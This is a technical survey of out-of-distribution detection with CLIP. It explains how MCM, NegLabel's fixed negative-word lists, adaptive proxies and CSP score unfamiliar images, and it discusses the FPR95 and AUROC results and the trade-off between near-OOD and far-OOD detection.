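# Fixed and adaptive proxies for out-of-distribution detection: what a single set of negative labels misses

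## Out-of-distribution detection and the use of proxies for unknown inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier covers. An ordinary image classifier always returns the best match from a fixed list of classes, so one that covers only birds and cars will label a tree as a bird or a car. Researchers call images from the listed classes in-distribution (ID) and all other images OOD. The distinction matters most where a confident wrong label does harm. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it meets an unfamiliar object.

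Most detectors use a score function S that should give high values to ID images and low values to OOD images. The detector accepts an image x when S(x) ≥ γ, where γ is a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Raising γ rejects more OOD images but also more ID ones. Researchers usually set γ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and focus on improving S.

### CLIP and scoring by known names

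CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it possible to build such a detector without training a classifier first. Its two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, map pictures and phrases to vectors (embeddings) in one shared space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that the embeddings of an image and its caption would be close together. Cosine similarity measures this closeness. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice the values fall in a narrow range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports around 0.3 for an image with a matching text and around 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

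To classify an image, a user writes the class names into a template such as "a photo of a dog", encodes each phrase, and picks the name whose vector lies nearest to the image's. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), calls this zero-shot classification, since it needs no example images of the classes. A softmax turns the similarities s₁ … s_C into shares that add up to 1:

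$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the shares respond to small differences in similarity. CLIP multiplies each similarity by 100 before the softmax (*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023), which is equivalent to τ = 0.01. At that setting, a name whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets a share e⁵, or about 148, times as large. At τ = 1, its share is only 1.05 times as large.

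Because the user supplies the class names, those names also determine which inputs count as OOD. If the list is "cat, dog", a wolf is OOD even though CLIP's training data may well include thousands of wolf images. Miyai and colleagues regard this as a sharp break with older definitions, under which an input was OOD relative to the model's training data.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, built a simple detector on this base, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). Its score is the largest softmax share over the ID names. They observed that an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to all the names, whereas for an ID image one name stands out, and the softmax magnifies that difference. They set τ to 1, while most of the later methods keep CLIP's 0.01. Their ID set was the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a photograph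 collection that ranges from dog breeds to kitchen tools. With the threshold set to keep 95% of ID images, MCM with the CLIP-B/16 model accepted 42.74% of OOD images, compared with 69.08% when the score was the largest cosine without the softmax.

MCM has no representation of anything outside its list of ID names. If those names are "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a wolf might have similarity 0.17 to the first and 0.22 to the second. At τ = 0.01, "dog" then gets 99.3% of the softmax total, because the softmax divides it between only two names. A poor photograph of a real dog might produce the same two similarities, in which case no threshold can separate the two photographs. If a third phrase, "wolf", is added and has similarity 0.27 to the wolf photograph, it gets 99.3% and leaves 0.7% for the two ID names together. For the photograph of the real dog, "dog" keeps most of its share if the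 image is closer to "dog" than to "wolf". A proxy is a vector that represents a class or unknown content and that the system compares with each image. Here "cat" and "dog" are ID proxies and "wolf" is an OOD proxy.

How much a score suffers from using only ID names depends on the ID classes. With ten ID classes and OOD images from twenty similar classes (such as wolf against dog), MCM accepted only 5% of the OOD images. With a thousand ID classes, an OOD image has far more chances to resemble one of them. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from the ImageNet-1k validation set that carry an ImageNet label but, on expert inspection, belong to none of the 1,000 classes. With CLIP-B/16, the best of seven scores that use only ID names accepted 87.0% of them. These images are an extreme case because the original labellers had also mistaken them for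 ID classes.

### Outliers as training images and as names

Training detectors on example outliers predates CLIP. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) further trained an existing classifier on ID images with their usual labels and, at the same time, on images from an unrelated collection, with equal probability for every class as the target. This lowered the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar content in general. For a classifier of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, exposure to other ImageNet images raised AUROC (the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD one) from 64.9% to 92.2%. The training and test outliers came from separate sets, so the gain reflects transfer to new kinds of outlier. A house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs as outliers could then detect emojis as OOD.

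The choice of outliers mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images instead, the network memorised the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method falls short when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle, and that random natural images carried little information for a dataset of manufacturing defects.

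CLIP allowed a much cheaper kind of exposure. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave it the names of the OOD classes next to the ID names, with no extra images and no training, and scored each image by the total share that fell on the ID names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{ID}} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{ID}} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{\text{OOD}} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

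With the 100 everyday classes of CIFAR-100 as in-distribution (ID) data and the ten classes of the related dataset CIFAR-10 as out-of-distribution (OOD) data, AUROC rose from 69.49% to 94.68%. When the OOD set was photographs of house numbers, the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

Fort and colleagues took the OOD class names from the test set, so their experiment relied on knowing in advance what it was meant to detect. Ming and colleagues objected that such a list is typically unavailable, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that little may be known in advance about the outliers in a real application. Outlier exposure can use outliers unrelated to those that appear at test time, but its success then depends on how well training on them prepares the classifier for the ones it encounters.

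Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much detection suffers when the names of the outlier classes are unknown. When they gave eight vision-language models the true names of all 522 outlier classes in their benchmark, the models accepted on average 13.8% of the OOD images as ID at the usual threshold. They then tried lists that a user could draw up without knowing those classes. The models accepted 58.6% of the OOD images with a language model's list of 20 close siblings for every ID class, and 74.6% with 5,000 dictionary words chosen for their distance from the ID names. The encoders can evidently tell most of these images from ID images when given the right words, so the main problem is that the other lists lack those words.

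### Near-OOD, far-OOD and two benchmarks

Fort and colleagues use one near-OOD and one far-OOD test set. CIFAR-10 is near-OOD because its cars, horses and frogs resemble the vehicles and animals of CIFAR-100. House numbers resemble nothing in CIFAR-100 and are far-OOD. For a dog-breed classifier, an unlisted breed would be near-OOD, and a texture or a landscape would be far-OOD.

The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD images as differing from the ID set only in meaning, and far-OOD images as differing in visual style as well. That criterion did not work for ImageNet-1k, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore sorted the OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. A near-OOD set in that benchmark is primarily one that is hard to detect,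 presumably because it resembles the ID set.

Most of the comparisons use two benchmarks, both with ImageNet-1k as the ID set. The table combines image counts from Rozumnyi and colleagues with descriptions from *SCOD* (2024) and *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

| OOD dataset | Content | Images | Four-dataset benchmark | OpenOOD benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 | yes | far |
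| SUN | 50 classes of scenes | 10,000 | yes | no |
| Places | scenes | 10,000 | yes | no |
| Textures | surface patterns | 5,640 | yes | far |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs from Flickr | 17,632 | no | far |
| SSB-hard | 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K | 49,000 | no | near |
| NINCO | 64 classes, checked by hand | 5,879 | no | near |

The four-dataset benchmark has no near-OOD part. Miyai and colleagues note that its OOD images are far from ImageNet in meaning, which may make them easy to reject. Testing only on far-OOD images can overstate how much a method improves detection. For a conventional classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, with ASH raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 95.74% but near-OOD AUROC only from 76.02% to 78.17%. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that several older OOD sets also contain ID images,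 so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them. Every image in NINCO was inspected to avoid this problem.

### Reading the two measures

The AUROC measures how well a method ranks ID images above OOD images across all thresholds, with 50% for chance and 100% for a perfect ranking. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

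A ten-image example shows how AUROC and FPR95 differ. Suppose five ID images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five OOD images score 0.75, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The ID image scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 88%. With so few images, keeping 95% of the ID set means keeping all five, so the threshold is 0.40. Two OOD images score above it, which makes FPR95 40%. If the weakest ID image had scored 0.60 instead, the AUROC would have risen only to 92%, but FPR95 would have halved to 20%. A few badly scored ID images can therefore have a large effect on FPR95 and little effect on the AUROC.

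That improvement from 40% to 20% is 20 percentage points, or one half in relative terms. Papers often report either figure with only a percent sign. Ming and colleagues write that a larger CLIP model reduced MCM's FPR95 by 4.57%, meaning that it fell 4.57 percentage points, from 42.74% to 38.17%. The relative reduction is 10.7%. Relative figures make small improvements look large when the error rate is already low. A drop from 2% to 1% also halves the error, but it changes the decision on only one OOD image in a hundred.

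Some older FPR95 figures are not comparable with those in the CLIP papers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as the class to detect, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. The CLIP papers treat ID as the class to detect, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

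### Static, task-adaptive and sample-adaptive proxies

Later methods kept the form of Fort and colleagues' score but replaced the unknown names with substitutes. NegLabel, by Jiang and colleagues, uses thousands of dictionary words, which they call negative labels. *AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) builds proxies from the test images themselves, and its terms are convenient for sorting the field.

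Static proxies are fixed before the first test image and do not change between OOD datasets. They still depend on the ID classes. Jiang and colleagues choose words that are far from the ID names, so a pet classifier and a car classifier get different lists. Each list stays the same whether the outliers are plants or unlisted dog breeds.

Task-adaptive proxies change to suit each OOD dataset, and all images in that dataset share them. "Task" here means the OOD dataset that the system faces, while the classes to recognise stay the same. On Textures, such proxies might shift towards weaves and stripes, and on SSB-hard towards close relatives of ImageNet's classes. Sample-adaptive proxies vary from image to image. AdaNeg stores features of earlier test images and weights them by their similarity to the current one, so two plant images from the same dataset can have different proxies. Both kinds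 of adaptation rely on unlabelled test images, so the system has to guess which ones are OOD before it can learn from them.

Zhang and Zhang justify that extra machinery by arguing that words picked once for all datasets may not describe the outliers that actually arrive. Near-OOD and far-OOD images appear to call for opposite choices. A word far from every ID name will rarely attract an ID image by mistake, but it also has little in common with an unlisted dog breed. The name of a neighbouring breed would catch that dog but might also pull listed dogs away from their own class. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results give some reason not to rule out a single fixed set for both kinds of outlier. When they merged their dictionary words with the language model's siblings into one static list, it did almost as well on their near-OOD images as the siblings alone (58.8% against 58.6% mean FPR95), and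 it beat both of its parts on several other datasets, including NINCO. Some of the trouble with static proxies may therefore come from which words they contain rather than from their being fixed.

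## NegLabel: one fixed list of negative words

NegLabel (Jiang et al., ICLR 2024) is a static method that AdaNeg and other adaptive methods build on. It selects its 10,000 negative labels using only the names of the ID classes, without training or example images. On the four-dataset benchmark, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with 43.93% for MCM, which uses the ID names and no negative labels. NegLabel's FPR95 ranged from 1.91% on the plants of iNaturalist to 43.56% on Textures.

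### How NegLabel chooses the words

The candidates come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Jiang and colleagues keep only its nouns and adjectives, because most other words either have a related noun or adjective or name nothing specific. That leaves tens of thousands of candidates. CLIP's text encoder turns each candidate and each ID name into a vector, and NegLabel computes a distance between candidate i and the K ID names:

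$$d_i = \operatorname{percentile}_{5\%}\{-\cos(\tilde e_i, e_1),\ \dots,\ -\cos(\tilde e_i, e_K)\}$$

Here ẽᵢ is the candidate's vector and e₁ … e_K are the vectors of the ID names. The minus sign turns similarity into distance. NegLabel keeps the 10,000 candidates with the largest distances. This step, which Jiang and colleagues call NegMining, takes a few minutes on one graphics card and runs once, before testing.

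For each candidate word, NegLabel sorts the 1,000 ImageNet names from closest to farthest and takes the distance to the name at the 5th percentile, which is about the 50th closest. A word can therefore count as distant even when a few ID names are close to it. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to the distance from the single closest name because a few ID names are far from the rest and would distort the ranking of candidate words. The choice has a modest effect on FPR95, which was 26.81% with the closest name, 25.40% at the 5th percentile and 28.08% at the 95th.

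ImageNet-1k includes over a hundred dog breeds, so the name of an unlisted breed probably has at least 50 close ID names, and NegMining will rank it as near and leave it out. However, a word that is close to only one or two ID names can still rank as distant and enter the list, where it may match images of those classes. The risk is greatest for a word that names a subtype of an ID class, because CLIP tends to give specific terms higher similarities than general ones, as *NegRefine* (2025) points out. The literature calls such a harmful entry a false negative label. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, consider the problem far from solved.

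Ideally, NegMining would pick words that are far from ID images, since the detector compares the words with images. Jiang and colleagues wanted a detector that needs only class names, so they used the names in place of ID images, reasoning that CLIP's training pulls an image and its description together.

### How NegLabel scores an image

NegLabel uses Fort and colleagues' score, the share of the softmax total that falls on the ID names. It replaces the known outlier names with the 10,000 selected words and sets the temperature to 0.01.

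This score adds up the shares of all the ID names, while MCM takes only the largest. This helps when an image matches two ID classes about equally well. Suppose a photograph of a husky has similarity 0.28 to both "husky" and "malamute", and 0.24 to a single negative label. The image clearly belongs to one of the two ID classes, and the sum is 0.99, but the largest share is only 0.50. The difference in performance was small in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Without the grouping step described below, the sum gave a higher AUROC than the largest share (93.76% against 93.46%) but a slightly worse FPR95 (28.19% against 27.48%).

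They saw a much larger effect when they replaced the ID photographs with sketches of the same classes. MCM's average FPR95 rose from 43.93% to 70.13%, while NegLabel's rose only from 25.40% to 27.42%. They again attribute the difference to CLIP confusing ID classes with each other, which happens more often with sketches and does less harm to a score that pools all the ID names. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of summing over the ID names, because NegLabel also uses negative labels.

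With thousands of words on the list, an ID image will sometimes match one of them by accident. NegLabel reduces the effect of these matches by splitting the 10,000 words into 100 groups of 100, computing the score separately for each group against all the ID names, and averaging the 100 results. For example, if an ID image has similarity 0.30 to its class name and, by accident, 0.32 to one negative label, and the other words are too far away to matter, it scores 0.12 with a single softmax. With groups, 99 of the scores are close to 1 and one is 0.12, so the average is 0.99. Grouping lowered the average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%, and the result hardly changed when the number of groups varied between 50 and 1,000.

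The same arithmetic applies to an OOD image that matches exactly one word. If the list happened to contain the name of an unlisted dog breed, the score for a photograph of that breed would also rise from 0.12 to 0.99, and the photograph would pass as ID. Averaging over groups therefore makes it easier to detect images that match many words slightly than images that match one word precisely. This does little harm for a landscape, which might match "meadow", "valley", "pasture" and dozens of others, but it could make an outlier that closely resembles an ID class much harder to detect.

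### The binomial argument for a long list

To explain why thousands of words should help, Jiang and colleagues analyse a simpler score. It ignores the ID names and counts how many negative labels an image matches, where a match means that the similarity exceeds some cutoff. An ID image matches any given label with probability p₁ and an OOD image with probability p₂. If the matches are independent, the count over M labels follows a binomial distribution with mean Mp and variance Mp(1−p), which for large M is close to a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The detector accepts images with few matches, and it sets the limit so that a share λ of ID images falls below it. The false positive rate is the share of OOD images that also fall below it:

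$$\mathrm{FPR}_\lambda = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\lambda\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + (p_1-p_2)\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below x, and z_λ is the point where Φ(z_λ) = λ. For FPR95, λ is 0.95 and z_λ is about 1.645.

With 1,000 labels and an ID match probability of 0.05, ID images match 50 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. To accept 95% of them, the detector accepts images with fewer than about 61 matches. If OOD images match each label with probability 0.10, they match 100 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The limit of 61 is four standard deviations below that average, so the detector accepts only about 0.002% of OOD images. If the OOD match probability is only 0.052, OOD images match 52 labels on average, and about 91% of them fall under the limit. That FPR95 is close to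 the 95% that a detector would get if it ignored the images.

M appears only in the second term of the numerator, multiplied by p₁ − p₂. If OOD images match the labels more often than ID images do, that term is negative, and a longer list lowers FPR95. In the unfavourable case above, 10,000 labels with the same two probabilities would bring FPR95 down from 91% to 76%. If the two probabilities are equal, FPR95 stays at 95% for a list of any length. If ID images match the labels more often, each additional label raises FPR95. The benefit of a long list therefore depends on how much more often its labels match OOD images than ID images, and p₂ depends on which OOD images arrive.

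The argument is weakest in assuming that the words match an image independently. "Meadow", "pasture" and "grassland" all match the same photographs, so 10,000 words provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests would. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that added words will start to overlap in meaning with earlier ones. Their more general version allows each word its own match probability but still treats the matches as independent.

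They also tested the counting score directly, with a cutoff of 0.25. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 3.47%, nearly as good as the full method, but on Places it accepted 89.44% of the OOD images. Its average AUROC was 78.12%, compared with 93.76% for the softmax score without groups. Counting matches with distant words is almost enough to detect plants. For scenes and textures, NegLabel depends heavily on the ID names and on how strongly each word matches, which the binomial argument omits.

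### How the length of the list affects detection

Jiang and colleagues varied the length of the list and compared the farthest words with words drawn at random from WordNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and the averages are over the four-dataset benchmark.

| Words in the list | Farthest words, average | Farthest words, iNaturalist | Farthest words, Textures | Random words, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
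| 100 | 99.24 | 99.30 | 99.18 | 45.00 |
| 200 | 46.20 | 2.59 | 69.01 | 40.97 |
| 1,000 | 36.14 | 1.35 | 56.79 | 35.69 |
| 2,000 | 30.42 | 1.17 | 48.10 | 34.99 |
| 10,000 | 25.40 | 1.91 | 43.56 | 34.69 |
| 20,000 | 26.56 | 3.16 | 44.40 | 34.23 |
| 50,000 | 31.67 | 6.89 | 53.01 | 34.03 |

The 100 farthest words are nearly useless, with an AUROC of 53%, while 100 random words give 90%. Jiang and colleagues explain that the words at the very top of the ranking are far from both the OOD and the ID images. In the formula, this makes p₁ and p₂ almost equal. The list's length doesn't explain the poor result, since a single group of 100 words from the top 10,000 had an FPR95 of 36.58%. *Activation Matters*, which introduces a later method that chooses words during testing, starts from the same problem, that words distant from the ID classes may also respond poorly to OOD images.

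Detection improves as the list grows to 10,000 words and then gets worse. The decline at 20,000 is more likely to occur because the added words begin to match ID images, which raises p₁. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to added words that are even less similar to the ID names, but NegMining adds words in order of decreasing distance, so the added words must be closer to the ID names than those already on the list. Results with random words level off at about 34%, so filtering by distance improves the result by roughly nine percentage points at 10,000 words.

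The best list length differs between OOD datasets. It was 2,000 words for iNaturalist and 10,000 for the other three, although iNaturalist's plant images are so easy to detect that the difference there is less than one point. The ID classes affect the best length more. When Zhang and Zhang ran NegLabel with the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID, they found that larger lists worked better and used 70,000 words. A list that long may include nearly all of the candidates, in which case filtering by distance removes few words. They do not explain why larger lists work better for CIFAR, but it is possibly because 10 or 100 class names cover so little of the vocabulary that few words are close enough to them to do harm.

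These experiments also affect how to read the headline result, because Jiang and colleagues compared list lengths on the same four OOD datasets that they used to compare NegLabel with other methods, and the default settings did best or close to best there. The text template made a particularly large difference. Changing it from the common "a photo of a …" to "The nice …", which they adopted, lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 from 36.78% to 25.40%. Most of that improvement came from Textures, where the rate fell from 72.11% to 43.56%. They varied the template only for NegLabel, so it is unclear how much of its margin over MCM comes from the wording.

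### Results on the four-dataset benchmark

The next table shows FPR95 in percent for each dataset, using CLIP-B/16. CLIPN, a competing method, trains an additional text encoder to represent negated class names. For the last row, Jiang and colleagues reran Fort and colleagues' score with the true names of the OOD classes at τ = 0.01.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
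| MCM | 32.20 | 38.80 | 46.20 | 58.50 | 43.93 |
| CLIPN | 23.94 | 26.17 | 33.45 | 40.83 | 31.10 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| True OOD names | 1.47 | 7.11 | 25.32 | 24.88 | 14.69 |

When NegLabel was published, it had the best average of the methods that Jiang and colleagues compared, including several that fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet's labelled images. It did better than MCM on all four datasets. It was slightly worse than CLIPN on Places and Textures, and nearly all of its 5.7-point average lead over CLIPN comes from a 22-point difference on iNaturalist.

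Jiang and colleagues attribute the result on iNaturalist to the data. ImageNet-1k has many classes of animals and food, while iNaturalist consists of plants, so the two share little vocabulary. Photographs in SUN and Places often show several things besides the labelled scene, and some of these may resemble ID classes. The list-length experiment fits this explanation. The 200 farthest words gave an FPR95 of 2.59% on iNaturalist but 50.87% on SUN, which suggests that many of the words most distant from ImageNet's names happen to suit plants.

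The row with the true names shows how much a better list could gain. The gain is almost nothing for plants, but the true names cut FPR95 from 43.56% to 24.88% on Textures and from 20.53% to 7.11% on SUN. So even on far-OOD data, which should suit distant words best, a fixed list misses a good deal that CLIP could detect with the right words. Zhang and Zhang later measured the mismatch between NegLabel's words and the real OOD names.

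WordNet may already contain the names of the OOD classes. Jiang and colleagues regard this as fair if the corpus is large enough, and compare it with testing CLIP on classes that its training data may have included. The average FPR95 was 30.59% with a general list of English words by part of speech, but 47.78% with titles of English Wikipedia articles, which is worse than MCM without any negative labels. On Textures, the Wikipedia titles gave an FPR95 of 86.68%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust across corpora, but the Wikipedia result suggests that its advantage depends on a vocabulary of ordinary nouns and adjectives.

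With narrower sets of ID classes, far-OOD detection is close to solved, and MCM was often nearly as good as NegLabel. On Stanford-Cars, a dataset of car models, NegLabel's average FPR95 was 0.01% and MCM's was 0.08%. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, NegLabel's was 0.13% and MCM's was 7.09%. Outside ImageNet-1k, NegLabel's largest gain over MCM was on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, where its average FPR95 was 12.84% and MCM's was 32.58%.

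NegLabel adds little computation at test time. Jiang and colleagues report about one extra millisecond per image for 10,000 words. In Zhang and Zhang's timing, NegLabel processed 592 images per second, compared with 625 for MCM.

### Why distant words suit far-OOD images better

In an invented example, the only ID class is "beagle", the only negative label is the distant word "meadow", and the temperature is 0.01. A photograph of a field, which is far-OOD, has similarity 0.20 to "beagle" and 0.27 to "meadow". Its score is 1/(1 + e⁷), or about 0.001, so the detector easily rejects it.

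A photograph of a foxhound, which is near-OOD, has similarity 0.29 to "beagle" and 0.21 to "meadow". Its score is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997, so the detector accepts it. Including "meadow" as a negative label doesn't lead the detector to reject the photograph, because a foxhound resembles a beagle far more than it resembles a meadow.

Adding the label "foxhound", to which the photograph has similarity 0.31, lowers the photograph's score to 0.12, so the detector can reject it. But the new label also lowers the scores of real beagles. For a beagle photograph with similarity 0.30 to "beagle", 0.20 to "meadow" and 0.29 to "foxhound", the score falls from 0.99995 to 0.73.

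That loss matters because some OOD images lose less. A basset hound image with similarity 0.29 to "beagle", 0.21 to "meadow" and 0.26 to "foxhound" drops only from 0.9997 to 0.95. Before "foxhound" was added, the detector correctly ranked the beagle just above the basset hound. Afterwards it ranks the basset hound well above the beagle. The new label lets the detector catch the foxhound but makes this beagle harder to tell from dogs of other, unlisted breeds.

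This is the central trade-off between distant and close negative labels. NegMining fixes the choice in advance, favouring distant labels for every OOD dataset.

SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets in the OpenOOD benchmark, illustrates the problem. Its classes come from ImageNet-21K, which takes its class names from WordNet, so NegLabel's candidate pool should contain names for most of them. The distance rule then removes many of those closest to ImageNet-1k's classes. According to *ANTS*, which describes a later method that generates labels during testing, the lack of negative labels similar to the ID names limits detection on near-OOD data. Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison supports this, since labels that a language model generated as close siblings of the ID classes caught more of their outliers than distant dictionary words did.

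### Near-OOD results and the evidence against a simple verdict

The table compares MCM and NegLabel on near-OOD tests, whose OOD images resemble the ID classes. These results do not show that distant words are useless on such tests. The first four rows come from Jiang and colleagues and the last three from Zhang and Zhang. ImageNet-10, -20 and -100 are subsets of ImageNet-1k with 10, 20 and 100 classes.

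| ID set | OOD set | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, NegLabel | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.00 | 5.10 | 98.60 | 98.86 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 13.04 | 4.60 | 98.09 | 98.81 |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 99.39 | 99.51 |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 60.00 | 40.20 | 87.20 | 90.19 |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard and NINCO | 79.02 | 69.45 | 60.11 | 75.18 |
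| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 30.86 | 28.75 | 91.92 | 94.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 75.20 | 71.44 | 71.00 | 70.58 |

NegLabel has the lower FPR95 in every row, but some of the margins are small enough to depend on the details of the experiment. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 6.00% for MCM, while *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports 5.00%. NegLabel's 5.10% is lower than the first figure but not the second. With the two datasets reversed, the same papers report 13.04% and 17.40% for MCM, and NegLabel's 4.60% is well below both.

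With ImageNet-1k as the ID set, NegLabel cut FPR95 on the far-OOD part of OpenOOD from MCM's 68.54% to 23.73%, a drop of 45 percentage points, compared with 10 points on the near-OOD part. AUROC improved more on near-OOD images, rising by 15 points, than on far-OOD images, where it was already 85% and rose by 10. Although NegLabel ranks near-OOD images much better than MCM does, it still accepts about seven in ten of them as ID at the usual threshold.

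CIFAR-100 is the clearest case of a gain limited to far-OOD data. NegLabel raised far-OOD AUROC from 76.00% to 89.68% on this dataset, but its near-OOD AUROC was slightly below MCM's. The list of 70,000 words used here probably included many close to the ID names, so the negative words' distance from those names may not be the only reason near-OOD detection didn't improve.

One plausible reason distant words help with images that resemble the ID classes is that, together, they act as a fixed standard for how strongly an image matches its best ID name. Suppose one group contains 100 negative labels and every image has similarity 0.20 to each of them. An ID image with similarity 0.30 to its class name scores 0.995, while a near-OOD image with similarity 0.25 to the same name scores 0.60, even though both images match the negative labels equally well. With only that one ID name and no negative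 labels, both images would score exactly 1. The effect fades as the resemblance grows, and a near-OOD image with similarity 0.29 scores 0.988, almost the same as the ID image. This would explain a partial gain on near-OOD data.

NegLabel also compares less well on near-OOD than on far-OOD data against detectors that use classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled images. Zhang and Zhang list five such detectors. All five had a higher near-OOD AUROC than NegLabel (79% to 82%, against 75.18%), but three had a lower far-OOD AUROC than NegLabel's 94.85%. These detectors use different networks and more than a million labelled images, so the comparison is weak evidence about the word list itself.

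Separating the effect of the words from the difficulty of the images would require varying the distance of the words and measuring near-OOD detection. Jiang and colleagues' main experiments on list length, percentile and random selection used iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, none of which is a near-OOD set. They support choosing distant words for far-OOD images but don't show whether the same choice is best for near-OOD ones. *A Close Look at Negative Label Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* also describes the performance of such methods as poorly understood when the negative labels differ widely from the real OOD classes.

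## Better fixed proxies: CSP, NegRefine and LAPT

Part of NegLabel's shortfall may come from its choice of words, which developers can improve without seeing any test images. Four later methods do this and then keep the vocabulary fixed during testing. The best known of them, CSP, has an average FPR95 of 17.51% on the four-dataset benchmark, slightly below the 18.92% of Zhang and Zhang's adaptive method, AdaNeg.

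### CSP: when more words help

Jiang and colleagues' binomial formula predicts that detection keeps improving as the list gets longer, but in their experiments it got worse beyond 10,000 words. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, traced the contradiction to the formula's assumption that the gap between the ID and OOD match probabilities, p₁ and p₂, is constant. In Chen, Gao and Xu's model, p₁ rises as the list grows. Once the list includes the whole pool, ID and OOD images match its words about equally often.

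Suppose the list takes a share r of a pool of N words, and p₁ climbs in a straight line from p₀, for the most distant words, to the OOD match probability p₂ at r = 1. With the threshold set to accept half of the ID images, which simplifies the algebra, the model gives

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{50} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{rN}\,(1-r)\,(p_2-p_0)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)-v}}\right)$$

where v is the variance of the OOD match probability from word to word. The factor √r grows because a longer list provides more evidence, and 1 − r shrinks because the added words lie closer to the ID classes. Their product is largest at r = 1/3. In Chen and colleagues' experiments the best share was 15% for NegLabel and 20% for CSP, so the straight line is only a rough guide.

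Under the formula, detection improves with a larger pool and a higher p₂, but the formula holds only if the words match images independently of one another. A bigger dictionary enlarges the pool but lowers p₂ and weakens independence, because it adds words that few photographs match, such as "metaphysics", and synonyms such as "cellphone" that repeat the evidence of "smartphone". NegLabel's average FPR95 rose from 25.40% with a pool of 70,000 words to 29.19% with 121,000 and 32.12% with 319,000.

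The model also assumes that p₂ does not depend on r, meaning that a word's distance from the ID names does not affect whether OOD images match it. This is plausible for textures but doubtful for near-OOD images, whose best-matching words are mostly close to the ID names.

### Adjectives joined to broad nouns

CSP, short for conjugated semantic pool, creates extra labels by joining each adjective in WordNet to a noun chosen at random from 14 general ones: area, creature, environment, item, landscape, object, pattern, place, scene, space, structure, thing, view and vista. This produces phrases such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place". "White creature" covers white animals of every species, so a white peacock can match a negative label even if "peacock" is missing from the list.

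These phrases replace NegLabel's plain adjectives and are used alongside its nouns. CSP keeps NegLabel's selection rule, grouping and score, but also averages several text templates for each label.

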